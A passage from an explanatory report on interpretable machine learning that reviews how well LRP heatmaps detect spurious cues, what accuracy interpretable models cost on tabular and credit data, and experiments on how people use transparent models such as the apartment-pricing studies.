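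These objections justify some similarity between maps, but not a map that hardly changes at all. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on a network's weights. The objections also do not affect the proof by Sixt and colleagues that positive-only maps lose information about the later layers, because that proof does not use randomised networks or SSIM.

Researchers still run the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* reports two other similarity measures and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to supplement others. After its researchers randomised the last three layers of an image network, the maps from an LRP variant had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, which indicates virtually no change, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56, which indicates a large change.

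Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is too strong if any remaining similarity counts as failure. A bad result is a good reason to investigate a method, but a good one means little on its own. The test should not be used to decide which of two methods is better.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can also deliberately train a network to rely on an irrelevant feature and check whether the explanations reveal it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, added a watermark to the corner of photographs of faces, making it bolder in most of the smiling faces and fainter in most of the others. A network trained to recognise smiles learned to use the watermark, and the LRP heatmaps clearly showed this. For some smiling faces, the mouth had almost no relevance. In one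 photograph of an unsmiling person, the mouth counted towards the correct answer and a bold watermark counted against it.

LRP has also exposed accidental cues. Delzer and Bender recount how Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that an image classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner. Other audits found a pneumonia network that relied on marks specific to each hospital. An accuracy test can easily miss such faults, because the test images usually contain the same tags and marks as the training images. The strongest practical case for relevance scores is that the heatmaps revealed a serious fault that accuracy tests would have missed.

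Finding a cue is much harder when nobody knows what to look for. Delzer and Bender point out that many heatmaps can look reasonable even if the network relies on a misleading cue, because not every image contains it. If the cue appears in 1% of images, an analyst who checks 50 random heatmaps has a 61% chance of seeing no examples of it, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, the analyst has to notice that something is wrong. Some cues, such as a colour cast over the whole picture, cover the same pixels as the object itself, so a heatmap cannot separate the two.

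A technique called SpRAy automatically groups similar heatmaps, so that an analyst can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy cleanly separated the zeros the network had recognised by colour from those it had recognised by shape. But Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with more complicated cues and very small groups, where an analyst most needs help.

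In a business table, a false cue at least appears as a named column. Suppose a fraud team investigated every payment from one shop and labelled far more fraud there than elsewhere. A network might learn to treat the shop's number as a sign of fraud, and a bar chart of relevance scores could show that number near the top. An analyst who knew about the investigation would understand the problem at once, but one who didn't might conclude that the shop was dishonest.

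### Comparing scores with outside knowledge

Sometimes scientists already know which inputs ought to matter. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied networks that identify cell types from gene activity. Biologists have lists of marker genes for the types of blood cell in the study. LRP ranked these genes far higher than a simple ranking by gene activity did. When the researchers divided the cell types into 22 subtypes, LRP ranked the marker genes higher for cells the network identified correctly than for those it got wrong.

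This is good evidence that the networks used real biology and that LRP detected it. A bad result would have been ambiguous, because the networks could have not used the marker genes or LRP could have missed them. The comparison included no other explanation method, so it does not show that LRP was better than SHAP or integrated gradients.

An accurate network may use its inputs differently from an expert. Higgs and colleagues used the equations of the Lorenz-63 system to calculate what each kind of explanation should look like if a network had learned the true physics. Their network forecast the system with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, yet its explanations could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. A loan officer who trusts a chart because it matches professional experience could therefore be misled about how the network works, and a chart that looks strange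 may be correct.

### When methods disagree

Developers can run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results, for example by counting how many of the top inputs two methods have in common. Krishna and co-authors compared six methods on four datasets in a 2022 paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The methods often disagreed, including about which inputs mattered most.

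For the loan applicant, basic LRP, SHAP and LIME with zero as the reference all rank years first and count accounts against the applicant, while the positive-only rule ranks accounts first and counts them in the applicant's favour. A loan officer with two of these charts would have no way to choose between them.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Higgs and colleagues conclude that different families of methods answer different questions. The same is true of a single method used with different baselines, as with the loan applicant's SHAP scores. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are right either, because they can share a fault, such as giving large scores to suppressors.

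People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so a bank that buys a model and its explanations from the same supplier has a reason to run its own tests.

### LRP on card fraud and customer churn

The study by Ullah and colleagues comes closest to a manager's situation because it applies LRP to tables of business data. One table covered 7,043 customers of a telecoms company, about 27% of whom had left. The other covered about 285,000 card payments, of which only 492 were fraudulent. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on both tables. They concluded that LRP was more effective than LIME and SHAP, based on its speed, its agreement with the other two methods, and the accuracy of new models that used only the inputs LRP had ranked highly.

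LRP was much faster than LIME and SHAP. On a laptop, it took one or two seconds to explain a case, while LIME took 22 and SHAP took 108. At those speeds, explaining 1,000 fraud alerts would take about half an hour or less with LRP, six hours with LIME and 30 hours with SHAP, although the times for LIME and SHAP depend on their settings. Speed matters to a team that has to decide while a payment is waiting, but it doesn't affect whether the explanations are true.

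On agreement, the study's own rankings are less flattering than its conclusion. These are the eight inputs that each method ranked highest for the card payments:

| Method | Highest-ranked inputs |
|---|---|
| LRP | V11, V4, V5, V20, V13, V18, V14, V12 |
| LIME | V11, V12, V10, V14, V4, V17, V3, V13 |
| SHAP | V12, V11, V14, V4, V17, V13, V3, V10 |

LIME and SHAP chose the same eight inputs, in a different order. LRP shared only five with them, though random choices would have shared about two. For the telecoms customers, the study's text gives five of LRP's top eight inputs as common to all three methods, but its table shows four.

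Agreement with LIME and SHAP cannot show that LRP is better than they are. If they are right, LRP is worse wherever it differs from them, and if they are wrong, agreeing with them is no advantage.

For the accuracy check, Ullah and colleagues took the eight inputs that most often had high LRP scores among customers who left and the eight that most often did among customers who stayed. They then trained new models on these 16 inputs instead of all 28.

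| Model of customer churn | Accuracy with 28 inputs | Accuracy with 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best convolutional network | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Random forest | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 76.5% | 76.2% |

The large improvement in the first row may be partly due to the better network's extra layers. A network with a structure closer to the original reached 84.6%. The other models gained or lost less than half a percentage point. The researchers also chose the inputs using test cases that the first network had classified correctly, so information from the test data may have inflated the new models' results.

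Ullah and colleagues' comparison also leaves out models retrained on 16 inputs chosen by LIME, by SHAP or at random. If many of the 28 columns contain overlapping information, almost any reasonable selection might have done about as well.

A more basic problem is that retraining tests a different network. The chosen inputs may help the new network predict which customers leave even if the original network did not rely on them. The result therefore supports using LRP to shorten a list of inputs, which is useful to a developer, but it is little evidence that a manager can trust the chart for a particular customer.

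The charts are also hard to interpret. For privacy, 28 of the 30 columns in the card dataset are mathematical mixtures of the original data with labels such as V11, so a fraud analyst who learns that V11 mattered most has nothing to investigate. The researchers also rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes the minus signs that mark evidence against a prediction.

The telecoms columns do have meaningful names. For one customer, the LRP chart highlighted a monthly contract, a fibre-optic connection, high charges and the lack of a phone service. Ullah and colleagues suggest offering such a customer a longer contract and removing some features to lower the charges. This may be sensible advice, but it does not follow from the chart, because a relevance score does not show the effect of changing an input. The company would need to run a trial with real offers to find out whether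 a longer contract would keep the customer.

A company could run better tests of whether LRP is faithful to its churn network with little work. It could add a column that is marked for most of the customers who left, retrain the network, confirm that scrambling the column lowers accuracy, and check whether LRP ranks the column near the top. It could also replace the original network's highest-ranked inputs with values from similar customers, and check whether the predictions change more than when it replaces randomly chosen inputs.

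## How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

If the telecoms company replaced its churn network with a scoring table, it would not have to test LRP, because the table shows how each score is calculated. But it would want to know how many more customers the table would misclassify. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data whose columns are already meaningful. Most comparisons on such data find a small gap in accuracy, though some find a large one. Matching a network's accuracy is harder with images, sound and text, because the interpretable model has to derive meaningful features from the raw data.

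### Very small models on 90 tables

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a company could use a simple model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. This figure has reached many managers. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) also gives a figure of 70%. Both articles summarise a study that their authors ran with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp.

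The study's own results contradict this. It covered 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The best black box beat the best simple model on 62 of them, or 69%, and simple models did at least as well on the other 28. The articles' writers may have swapped the two figures or counted the simple models' small losses as ties. The second explanation is possible because the gap was small on most datasets and very large on only a few. On a few others, the simple models won by a wide margin.

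Goethals and colleagues limited their simple models, which were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions, to seven parts each, such as seven rules. The black boxes were neural networks with one hidden layer, random forests (large collections of decision trees), support vector machines, and versions of the simple models with more than 50 parts. They tuned both groups the same way, by trying many settings and checking each on held-out training data, but then picked the best model in each group by its score on the test data. This inflates both groups' scores, probably more for the black boxes because there were more of them to pick from.

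The accuracy gap tended to be larger where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second result fits Rudin's argument that noise favours simple models.

Goethals and colleagues also trained simple models to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. These copies were slightly more accurate on average than simple models trained directly, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise. But the researchers chose each copy from five methods and each direct model from only three, which may explain part of the improvement. If a bank replaced the black box with such a copy, the copy would show exactly how the bank made its decisions.

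### Additive models and pre-trained networks

A limit of seven parts rules out most GAMs. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned the models extensively, with 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each table. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. A black box is therefore not always more accurate, but this finding doesn't establish how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using a GAM.

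An organisation also has to pick the right interpretable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. When the outcome was an amount, the leading methods were usually GAMs built by boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. When the outcome was a category, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably show which would do best. A lender that finds one scoring table inaccurate has therefore learned little about how accurate the alternatives would be. Trying several takes computing time, and the methods that search for the shortest models took much longer to train.

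The black boxes have improved too. Some recent neural networks learn from huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, before they see any of a lender's data. The lender then gives the network past cases along with a new applicant, and the network predicts that applicant's outcome without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods, including several of these networks, on 14 tables of loan defaults. The table shows average results for five of the methods. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

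| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.740 | 69.4% |
| T2G-Former (best network without pre-training) | 0.749 | 71.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| TabPFN-3 (pre-trained network) | 0.764 | 72.7% |

Logistic regression was substantially less accurate than the best model, by 6.1 percentage points. Tuning does not explain the gap, because the researchers gave each tunable method 20 attempts to find good settings and did not tune the pre-trained networks.

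But the 6.1 points are the accuracy lost by choosing logistic regression, not by requiring an interpretable model in general. Baesens and colleagues did not test a scoring table or a GAM, which is not limited to straight-line effects. On tables with more than 99 columns, they also compressed the columns into mathematical mixtures before training. At least two of the 14 tables were this wide, and a loan officer could not have read the logistic regression models trained on them.

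*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a study of heart disease, did include a GAM. (Leakage means that some inputs give away the answer.) The study reports an AUC of 0.843 for both the GAM and an ordinary neural network, and 0.844 for both CatBoost and TabICL, a pre-trained network. The GAM scored all 88,413 people in the test data in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes. The study shows that a readable model can match the newest networks on a large table, though it covers a single medical problem and its result may not carry over to lending.

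The gap in credit also depended on the data. With only 750 past loans, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers had defaulted, logistic regression (0.689) overtook CatBoost (0.683), though TabPFN-3 stayed ahead at 0.718. The gap was much wider in predicting how much of a loan the lender would lose after a default, where linear regression explained 34% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%.

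TabPFN-3 was good at ranking borrowers but underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 tables, by 1.4 percentage points on average. For 10,000 loans, that is about 140 more defaults than the bank expected. Logistic regression's estimates of the default rate were almost exactly right on average. A bank can correct TabPFN-3's bias once it notices it.

The ordinary network in the table, the kind that basic LRP was designed for, did worse than boosted trees. The largest gain came from a pre-trained network, whose predictions depend on both the lender's past cases and patterns learned in earlier training. Baesens and colleagues list as an open question whether relevance scores for such a network stay the same when the past cases change. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pre-trained networks are typically 2–4 points more accurate than boosted trees on more general tabular data, so lenders may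 well be tempted to use models whose explanations nobody has tested much.

### A readable network for insurance prices

A neural network can be part of an interpretable model if its designers restrict how it combines the inputs. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, built one that gives each input its own small network, and each selected pair of inputs another:

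s = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each f is a small neural network. An analyst can run it on every possible driver's age, for example, and plot the result as a curve, so nobody needs to understand its weights. The model is therefore a GAM whose curves are neural networks. The pairs cover interactions, such as a powerful car adding more risk for a young driver than for an older one.

Three restrictions make the model more practical for insurers. It drops inputs and pairs of inputs that matter little, it keeps the curves smooth so that prices do not jump between similar customers, and it can force a curve to only rise or only fall. An insurer could use the last restriction to ensure that a driver with more past claims never pays less, other things being equal.

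Laub and colleagues report that the model predicted better than traditional insurance models and black boxes in most of their tests on artificial and real data. They designed the model themselves, and Billa and colleagues warn that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that insurers must give up readable effects to benefit from neural networks.

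### What one percentage point is worth

A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 100 more mistakes over 10,000 decisions. Their cost depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a bank loses $5,000 when it lends to someone who defaults and $500 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The 100 extra mistakes would cost $500,000 if they were all loans that defaulted, but $50,000 if they were all refusals of good borrowers.

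A less accurate model can be cheaper. In a hypothetical example, the black box is right 90% of the time and the scoring table 89%.

| | Black box | Scoring table |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who default | 500 | 400 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Total mistakes | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Total cost | $2,750,000 | $2,350,000 |

The scoring table makes 100 more mistakes than the black box but saves the bank $400,000, because it makes fewer of the expensive kind. The bank could probably cut the cost of the black box's mistakes too by refusing more applicants, so a fair comparison would use the cheapest cut-off for each model.

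Accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is rare. In one of the credit datasets that Baesens and colleagues used, 22.1% of cardholders defaulted. A model that predicted no defaults would be 77.9% accurate on that dataset but useless to a lender.

A one-point gap in accuracy may also be due to chance. If two models disagree on 10% of cases and the bank tests them on 1,000 past loans, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point advantage is weak evidence that the black box is better. With 10,000 test loans, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, and the same advantage would be convincing.

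### Images: prototypes and concepts

INSEAD Knowledge makes an exception for images, audio and video, where a black box may be the only practical choice. Researchers have tried to make networks for such data more readable by restricting their last steps.

The bird classifier by Chen, Li and colleagues is a *prototype network*, which scores a picture by its similarity to parts of training pictures, called prototypes. They reported in 2019 that their design was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. Suppose an insurer used one to sort photographs of damaged cars. One area of a photograph might have a similarity of 0.8 to a crushed bumper from an earlier claim. If that prototype has a weight of 5 for "expensive repair", it adds 4 points to that category's score. A claims handler can compare the two pictures and judge whether the match makes sense.

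A *concept-bottleneck network* uses named concepts instead of example pictures. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design, one part of the network turns the input x into concept values c, and a second part predicts the outcome y from those values alone:

x → c → y

For the damaged car, the concepts might be "airbag deployed", "frame bent" and "headlight broken". With values of 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0 and weights of 2, 3 and 0.5, the score is 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.6. The handler can see that the airbag adds the most to the score, and can correct the score if the airbag did not deploy.

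The main drawback is the work of labelling every training picture with each concept as well as the outcome. Accuracy also falls if the list of concepts leaves out something important, such as water damage.

Critics of both designs object that the readable parts may not mean what they appear to mean. A prototype network measures similarity with its own internal numbers, so it may match two photographs of damaged bumpers because both are dark or blurred. The handler assumes that it matched them because of the damage.

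A concept can also carry hidden information. Training pushes the value for "headlight broken" towards 1 whenever a headlight is broken, but doesn't force it to be exactly 1. The network could learn to give 0.98 for expensive makes of car and 0.92 for cheap ones. Both values look like "yes" to the handler, but with a weight of 10, the difference adds 0.6 points to the expensive car's score for reasons unrelated to headlights. Rounding each concept to yes or no would remove the hidden information, and probably some of the accuracy.

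In both designs, the last step is as easy to follow as a scoring table, but its inputs still come from a black box.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the concept design to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They built software that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and a second program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words) with these concepts. Steerling-8B passes its computation through a concept layer just before it produces words, and the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from that layer.

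No list of concepts can cover everything in language, so these designs add an "unknown" channel for the remaining information, and training encourages it to carry something different from the named concepts. This protects accuracy, but the information in that channel has no readable name. If most of a prediction came from it, the contributions would still add up exactly to the prediction but would explain very little.

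Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which had used 2–16 times as much computing power in training. Some of that gap may come from the smaller training budget rather than from interpretability. Madsen and colleagues also trained models with and without the concept layer, matching their computing budgets over a thousandfold range. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with the budget. Larger models also identified the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them. The matched comparison is stronger evidence than the benchmark results, but the company tested its own design, and the loss may not stay constant in the much larger models that lead the field.

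The criticism of concept networks also applies here. Software assigned the labels, so a concept called "fraud" covers whatever the software marked as fraud, which might include ordinary news about banks. Users can check a label by strengthening or suppressing the concept and seeing whether the text changes as the label suggests. But even if every label is right, nobody can read through 33,000 concepts. An analyst who used such a model to sort customer complaints would see the few concepts that counted most for one complaint, which is a local explanation rather than a model short enough to read in full.

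### How much accuracy people say they would give up

An organisation can use different models for different cases. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, paired a black box with a list of rules and let the user choose between them for each case. The table shows one of their lists, which predicts from a survey whether a child will commit an offence. For each rule, the table gives the accuracy of both models on the children that rule covers.

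| Rule | Share of children covered | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The first rule covers more than four-fifths of the children and is as accurate for them as the black box. Using the rules for everyone would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and nearly half of that loss comes from the 2.6% of children covered by rule 4. A system that used the black box only for the difficult cases could avoid most of the loss, but it would give no reasons in those cases, where a decision-maker may need them most.

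Pan and colleagues then asked 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule. The researchers discarded ten responses that failed their checks. Each participant saw 12 predictions about income, credit or reoffending, with the estimated accuracy of a rule and of a black box, and chose between the two.

About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box, and about 60% did when it was 5% less accurate. These losses are relative, so if the black box is right 80% of the time, a rule with a 4% loss is right 76.8% of the time. At least 30% of participants still chose the rule at a 25% loss, which in the same example would make it right 60% of the time.

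The survey participants had nothing at stake, and a manager who had to bear the consequences of the extra mistakes might be less willing to give up accuracy for an interpretable model. The black box in the survey also came with no explanation. Someone choosing between a scoring table and a network with a chart of relevance scores might give up less accuracy for the table, even if the chart were misleading.

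## Experiments in which people use transparent models

Many people in Pan and colleagues' survey would give up some accuracy for a rule they could read, but the survey did not test whether reading the rule would help them decide. Other researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions, showing only some of them how the model works, and comparing what the two groups do.

### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

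In their apartment-price study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The model was a linear regression, and the apartments were on New York's Upper West Side. Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The researchers gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and chose ordinary apartments for which both predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from the display, not the quality of the predictions.

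Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own price. The researchers calculated two measures from these answers:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own price|

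Suppose a participant expects the model to predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and then settles on $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000. A low simulation error means that the participant can anticipate the model. A low deviation means that the participant follows it. Following the model was a good idea for the ordinary apartments because it was more accurate than the participants. The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

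| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation | Error of participants' own prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The two-input model with visible weights was by far the easiest to anticipate. With eight inputs, however, people who saw the weights were worse at anticipating the model than people who did not. The negative weight on the total number of rooms may have confused them. The model lowered its price estimate for each additional room because the total overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Someone who expects more rooms to raise the price could easily take this for an error, much like the negative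 weight on bonuses in the pay example.

People did not follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one, although they said they were slightly more confident in it (by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). Seeing the weights did not make their own price estimates more accurate either. The average errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average apartment's price. All four groups were much more accurate than the group without a model, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

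The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The model added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment. To exploit this, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, although they would leave little space for anything else.

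In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistake less than people who could not. Their price estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the cause of the mistake was visible in the weights.

The experiment also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that the model overpriced. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one. Among those with a model, visible weights led to larger errors.

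But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the flaw themselves by reading the weights, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Visible weights can evidently help someone looking for faults in a model, even if they don't help someone pricing one apartment after another. A bank with a scoring table should therefore have experienced officers look for cases it would score absurdly before anyone uses the table, rather than count on them to notice the problem when such an applicant turns up.

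### Guessing first and flagging unusual cases

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's predictions and could revise their prices. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's prediction − first price|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises their estimate to $1.05 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the model gives 0 and adopting its price gives 1. Weight of advice can distinguish a person who moved towards the model from one who already agreed with it, whereas deviation cannot.

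The main result was again that people did not follow the small visible model significantly more closely than the large hidden one. Another group, who believed the predictions came from a "human expert", did not follow them more closely either. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment than those who did not.

The researchers proposed two reasons. One was information overload, meaning that the weights might distract people from the apartment itself, and pricing it first would make them look at it properly. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. People who understood the small model guessed, correctly, that it would predict a high price,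 which may have pulled their own price up. People who could not see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed lower.

The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, left out the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a message that flagged unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows the average prices participants gave for two apartments that the model overpriced, so a lower price means they corrected the model more.

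| One-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms | Weights visible, no message | Weights hidden, no message | Weights visible, message | Weights hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain this. With the message, there was no significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not. This fits the overload explanation, although the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about.

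The evidence for flagging is stronger than the evidence for guessing first, because participants were randomly assigned to see the message or not. The evidence for guessing first comes from comparing separate experiments. The third experiment also had fewer practice apartments, and its participants saw every test apartment twice.

Flagging would be harder in a bank. The researchers knew which apartments the model had overpriced and flagged only those. A bank's software would have to identify unusual applicants, and the model would be right about some of them. The experiment cannot show whether officers would overrule good predictions for flagged applicants.

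Guessing first may also become less useful over time. In a smaller experiment, people gave their own price for each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the small visible model gave first prices that were closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier apartments. Learning the weights is usually helpful, but the first guess is then no longer an independent check. This might well happen to an officer who had used the same five-line table for a year.

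Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that a transparent but complex display may do harm. They suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks to see them, but did not test this.

### Teachers and property workers

In these experiments, people who could not see the model's weights got no explanation, so the results cannot show whether a visible model is better than a chart of relevance scores. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reported a comparison closer to that choice, with 168 participants who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education group saw models that predicted which students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The property group saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, so that a county could decide which houses its tax assessors should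 inspect.

Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a diagram of a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest shown with or without a SHAP chart. For each model, they predicted how it would classify one student or house and named the input that most influenced its classifications overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

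Black boxes and interpretable models did not differ significantly on either task. People found the interpretable models more confusing. On average, people predicted the model's output best when they used the black box without SHAP in education and the black box with SHAP in housing.

However, even the people given the black box without SHAP saw some explanation. Everyone saw an overview of the model's purpose, its inputs and how important each input was overall, with darker shading for the more important ones. The people with interpretable models also saw a formula or a tree. The study therefore suggests that a formula or tree adds little to a ranked list of inputs when people answer simple questions. It doesn't show that people understand a black box with no explanation as well as they understand an interpretable model.

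The tasks were also rough measures of understanding. Each participant made only one yes-or-no prediction per model, which guessing would get right half the time. A teacher could predict that a student with a poor first-year grade would fail without knowing anything about the model. Finding no significant differences in a sample of this size does not prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand.

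People in the housing study agreed more about which input was most important when the model was a linear formula than when it was a tree. With the formula, 71 of 84 people named the house's grade. With the tree, 30 people named the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick an input from the top or the ends of the tree, even though the overview showed which one was most important. The formula helped less when people had to predict the model's output for a particular case, perhaps because they had to work out the sum themselves. A scoring table with small whole numbers would make the arithmetic easier, but the study did not include one.

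About a third of participants gave ratings that put them in a "confused" group, and this group was worse at predicting the output, except with the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues attribute this to information overload, as in the apartment experiments. Difficulty with the task could also have caused the ratings, because people who struggle with a task are likely to call the display confusing.

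The best black box had an accuracy of 0.89 and the best interpretable model 0.88 in both settings. The gap was wider among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, which is as many as the assessors could inspect. The best black box was correct for about 85% of these houses and the best interpretable model for about 78%. However, the property workers saw a different black box, a random forest, which was correct for about 78%, the same as the tree. The study found no general trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, but an assessor's office that required an interpretable model could still make about seven fewer correct inspections in every hundred.

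### Rules or weights

An organisation that wants a readable model still has to choose what kind. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared decision trees with weighted sums in a study of 340 lay people. Both approximated a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types from six measurements, and both agreed with it in 90% of cases. Participants predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases they tried to reverse the answer by changing one measurement.

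People given rules predicted more accurately when they could see them. On mushrooms, 78.7% of their predictions were right with the decision tree in view and 63.9% without it, while guessing would give 50%. On wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them.

Neither weights nor rules were better overall. When people worked from memory, those given weights did better on wine than those given rules (72.3% against 63.9%). When people could see the explanation, those given rules did better on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), where the measurements had less straightforward effects on the answer. The mushroom result favours rules for an officer who keeps the model on the screen, but only if rules suit the data.

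In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help to explain the results. Some students who were given weights did rough arithmetic, but others ignored the numbers and remembered only which measurements moved the answer in which direction. That is easier to remember than a tree, where students had to recall both the next measurement and its threshold. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72.

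Reversing the answer was much harder. On wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. Some students repeated a change they had made in an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. The explanations also contributed to the failures, because the network's answer did not always change where the stand-in's did. A real scoring table has no such mismatch, so applicants and officers might do better with one.

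These results come only from participants who passed a short comprehension test on the instructions. The researchers excluded the 300 who failed, almost half of those they recruited.

### Seeing the curves and adjusting the prediction

Seeing how a model works might also make people more willing to use it. Many people avoid a model's predictions even when the model is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a GAM's curves reduce this aversion. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They knew the model was wrong by 80 bicycles on average.

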